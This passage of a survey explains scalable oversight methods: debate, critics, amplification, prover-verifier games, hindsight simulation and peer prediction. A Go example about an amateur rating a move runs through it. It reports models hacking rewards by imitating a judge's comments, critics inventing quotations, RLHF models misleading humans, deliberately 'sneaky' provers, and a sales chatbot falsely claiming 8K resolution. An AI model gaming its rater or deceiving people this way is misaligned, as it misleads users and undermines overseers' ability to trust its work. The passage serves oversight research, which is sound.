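Each further round adds another step to this pattern. Irving and colleagues show that with enough rounds and perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

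The halving method fails if the steps involve chance, because Alice could describe a run of luck in which each step is plausible but the whole is extremely unlikely. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that also cover systems with randomness, where the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation even if the dishonest side uses vastly more.

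A second problem is that Bob may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. Alice can split her claim into many smaller ones, only one of them false, so that neither she nor Bob could work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this an obfuscated argument, and gives the example of testing whether a large number is prime. In its version of debate, Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, so he doesn't have to point to the false one. The paper proves limits on how much such a trick can distort his estimates.

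All these methods need the argument to break down into steps the judge can check. Irving and colleagues think a person could sometimes check one logical step in mathematics she has never studied, but note that human reasoning often uses concepts nobody can formalise, or combines many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose a program prefers G because of a pattern it learned over millions of games, and there is no time to play the game out. The debaters then have nothing to show the amateur, and G keeps its low mark. Irving and colleagues are partly willing to accept such losses, because an answer nobody can explain may be dangerous to use.

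### What judges gain from a debate

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and any quotations that a program had verified. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

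| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by having the models write several and choosing the one most likely to win over a judge. This made AI judges more accurate when they heard two debaters, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser, because wrong advisers gained more from it than right ones did. The amateur faces the same risk if only the program that proposes a move gets to explain it.

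However, a large part of a debater's job in this experiment was to find the right quotation, whereas the amateur can already see the whole board but lacks skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the weaker AI judge had all the same information as the debaters. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task. But when they had the same information as the debaters, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

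Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it thought was right, which is closer to how a developer would use one. The judges agreed with it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also accepted slightly fewer of the right ones. So an opponent would help the amateur reject bad moves, but good ones like G would get somewhat less credit.

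People are also vulnerable to a single persuasive model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people weren't confident in their answer, AI models could persuade them of a falsehood as easily as of the truth. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But 45% of the initial answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A rater will usually be unsure about an unfamiliar action, which puts her in the group that was as easily persuaded of falsehoods as of the truth.

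Newer experiments help explain why debate works in some settings and fails in others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles and a second model, the critic, say whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's accuracy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. It made no difference in the other two.

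In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. These differences may explain why only some pairings succeeded, but five pairings are too few to be sure. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right ones about as often as before. Further rounds of argument brought no further improvement.

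*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studies the situation closest to the amateur's, because about half of the judges began with a false belief. The experiments included 507 people and covered ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

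This shows that a debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

Letting the judges discuss the case may make them less likely to recognize a good action that only one of them understands. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than those in the minority with the wrong answer corrected theirs. In more varied panels, the opposite happened.

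### Training against a critic

Experiments that measure judges' accuracy don't show what an agent learns from the judges' ratings. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became four percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured whether such training makes the agent itself better at its task.

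They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the fraction of times it accepted the answer. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, arguing against the solution before the judge decided. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's.

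| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge could solve 66.7% of these problems itself, and the model started slightly below that. The model overtook the judge in both versions, and the critic closed 45% of the remaining gap between the judge's marks and the correct answers.

The critic made a bigger difference later in training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver had learned to write comments that looked as though they came from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

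A critic can also persuade the judge to reject a good solution. In early tests without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate because its long arguments impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem. If six of the eight readings accept a correct solution, its reward is 0.75. If a false criticism turns four of those six into rejections, the reward falls to 0.25. In Go, a made-up refutation of G could again leave it rated below B. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

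Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The Go program is in the same position when it correctly rates G as good but the amateur doesn't know that G is good.

### Critics and assistants

A developer can use a critic without holding a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for flaws in a model's answers, sometimes with a list of model-written criticisms. With the list, they found more flaws at every level of severity in about the same time, and rated the answers lower.

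Lower marks are useful when the rater has been too generous. A critic that shows the amateur why a 30% move loses makes it safer to give her the signed value score, which has no cap to protect against overrated moves. But she already rates G too low, and a list of its possible flaws would lower her rating further. To raise her rating, the critic would have to show what is wrong with her objection to G, for example by showing how the program saves a stone that she thinks is lost.

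A critic rewarded for finding flaws may also invent them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew what a critic should find. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, noting whether each was comprehensive and whether it included imaginary bugs or trivial complaints. A critique can both find a serious bug and make a false claim, so a single overall score would hide how often critics mislead the rater.

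Instead of a critic, the rater could have an assistant who answers her questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, which builds up the training signal for a hard problem from the solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains a simple version. A person answers questions with the help of a model $M$, and we can write the answers of this team as $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. Training then makes the next model imitate the team:

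$$M_{\text{next}}\approx\mathrm{Amp}(M)$$

The improved model replaces the old one on the team, and the process repeats. In the overview's version, the team also inspects the model as it changes.

To judge G, the amateur could ask how White is likely to reply, what Black should do in each case and how often Black wins from the resulting positions. She might arrive at 80% by combining the answers, although she couldn't have worked out any of them herself. The model doesn't stay at her level because the team it copies gets better each round. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way by copying its own search.

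But the amateur has to think of the right questions. Irving and colleagues consider debate better in this respect, because an opponent looks for the weak point for her. Small errors can also add up. If her conclusion depends on 100 answers and each is right 99% of the time, they are all right only 37% of the time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei found that their method could learn complex behaviour without any outside reward, but their tests used algorithmic problems and didn't measure how often a plausible wrong answer would mislead a person.

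### The price of being understood

Training an agent to be right doesn't automatically make it good at showing people that it is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a model that was rewarded only for correct answers to questions, or for programs that passed every test. Its work became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, and people tended to say they were unsure. Training on human approval instead taught the model to persuade people even when it was wrong.

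In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that were both correct and easy to check. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

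The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round the verifier first learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then wrote solutions in one of two roles, helpful or "sneaky". In both roles it earned reward for convincing the verifier, but the helpful prover's solutions had to be correct and the sneaky prover's had to be incorrect. The next round's verifier also trained on the solutions from both roles.

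By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. The helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". The Go program would incur a similar loss if it could explain B to the amateur but not G. It would then play B and win 70% of games instead of 90%.

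The mistakes in the deceptive solutions became more subtle from round to round, and people noticed fewer of them, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The verifiers became harder to fool over the same rounds. The method needs the correct answers during training, so it can't yet teach an agent to explain actions whose value nobody knows.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid some of the tax by separating the reasoning that finds an answer from the argument that proves it. The Go program could then choose G by any method and look for an explanation afterwards. This would help only when there is an explanation the amateur can follow.

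### Showing the rater what happens next

A rater doesn't need an explanation if she sees the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots with simulated consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In one task, a chatbot advised customers who could buy one of three products or nothing. Each customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the chatbot could see the products' features.

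In ordinary training, an AI model playing the customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. Under RLHS, the simulated customer made a decision and found out whether the product met the requirement before rating the chatbot. This information came from a separate simulation that didn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot couldn't improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic.

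The researchers then had 200 people use one of two finished chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The benefit to a customer was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
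|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the result, they rated the two chatbots about equally. The one trained on immediate ratings had learned to hide bad news. In one case, it said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. On average, its customers would have been better off buying nothing. This experiment gives the clearest measure, among those on helping raters, of how much harm a persuasive wrong answer can do and how much of that harm goes away when the rater sees the consequences.

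The television was an easy case for a simulator because a list of features settles whether it has 8K resolution. A simulator can show that G is good only if it plays the rest of the game as well as the program does. If it played like the amateur, Black would win 40% of the simulated games, and she would mark G down with more confidence than before. Basing approval on simulated results also rewards any trick that works in the simulator, which is why Farquhar and colleagues ranked this among the less safe ways of forming approval.

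### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Sometimes nobody can explain an action to the rater or simulate its consequences. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes a score for such cases that builds on peer prediction, the family of methods that includes the "surprisingly popular" rule. Several models answer the same question, and an expert, who may be much weaker than the models, tries to predict one model's answer. A second model earns credit if reading the second model's answer helps the expert make that prediction. A developer can use the resulting ranking to compare or train models. The paper reports that the method resists deception by models stronger than the expert.

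A simple score of this kind is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{other model's answer}\mid\text{this model's answer})}{P(\text{other model's answer})},$$

where both probabilities are the expert's. Suppose the amateur gives a 30% chance that a second Go program will also choose G. After reading the first program's analysis, she raises this to 80%. If the second program does choose G, the first one scores $\ln(0.8/0.3)\approx 0.98$. She never has to decide whether G is a good move.

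The first program would lose points for a persuasive analysis of a bad move if the second program then chose something else, because the analysis would have made the amateur's predictions worse. But it would also lose points for a real discovery that the second program hasn't made. Suppose the first program's analysis of G lowers the amateur's estimate for B from 60% to 15%, but the second program doesn't see the point of G and chooses B. The first program then scores $\ln(0.15/0.6)\approx -1.39$, even though its analysis was right.

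The score can therefore reward an action that the rater doesn't understand, as long as other models recognise it too. It also rewards shared mistakes like those Goel and colleagues found among capable models.
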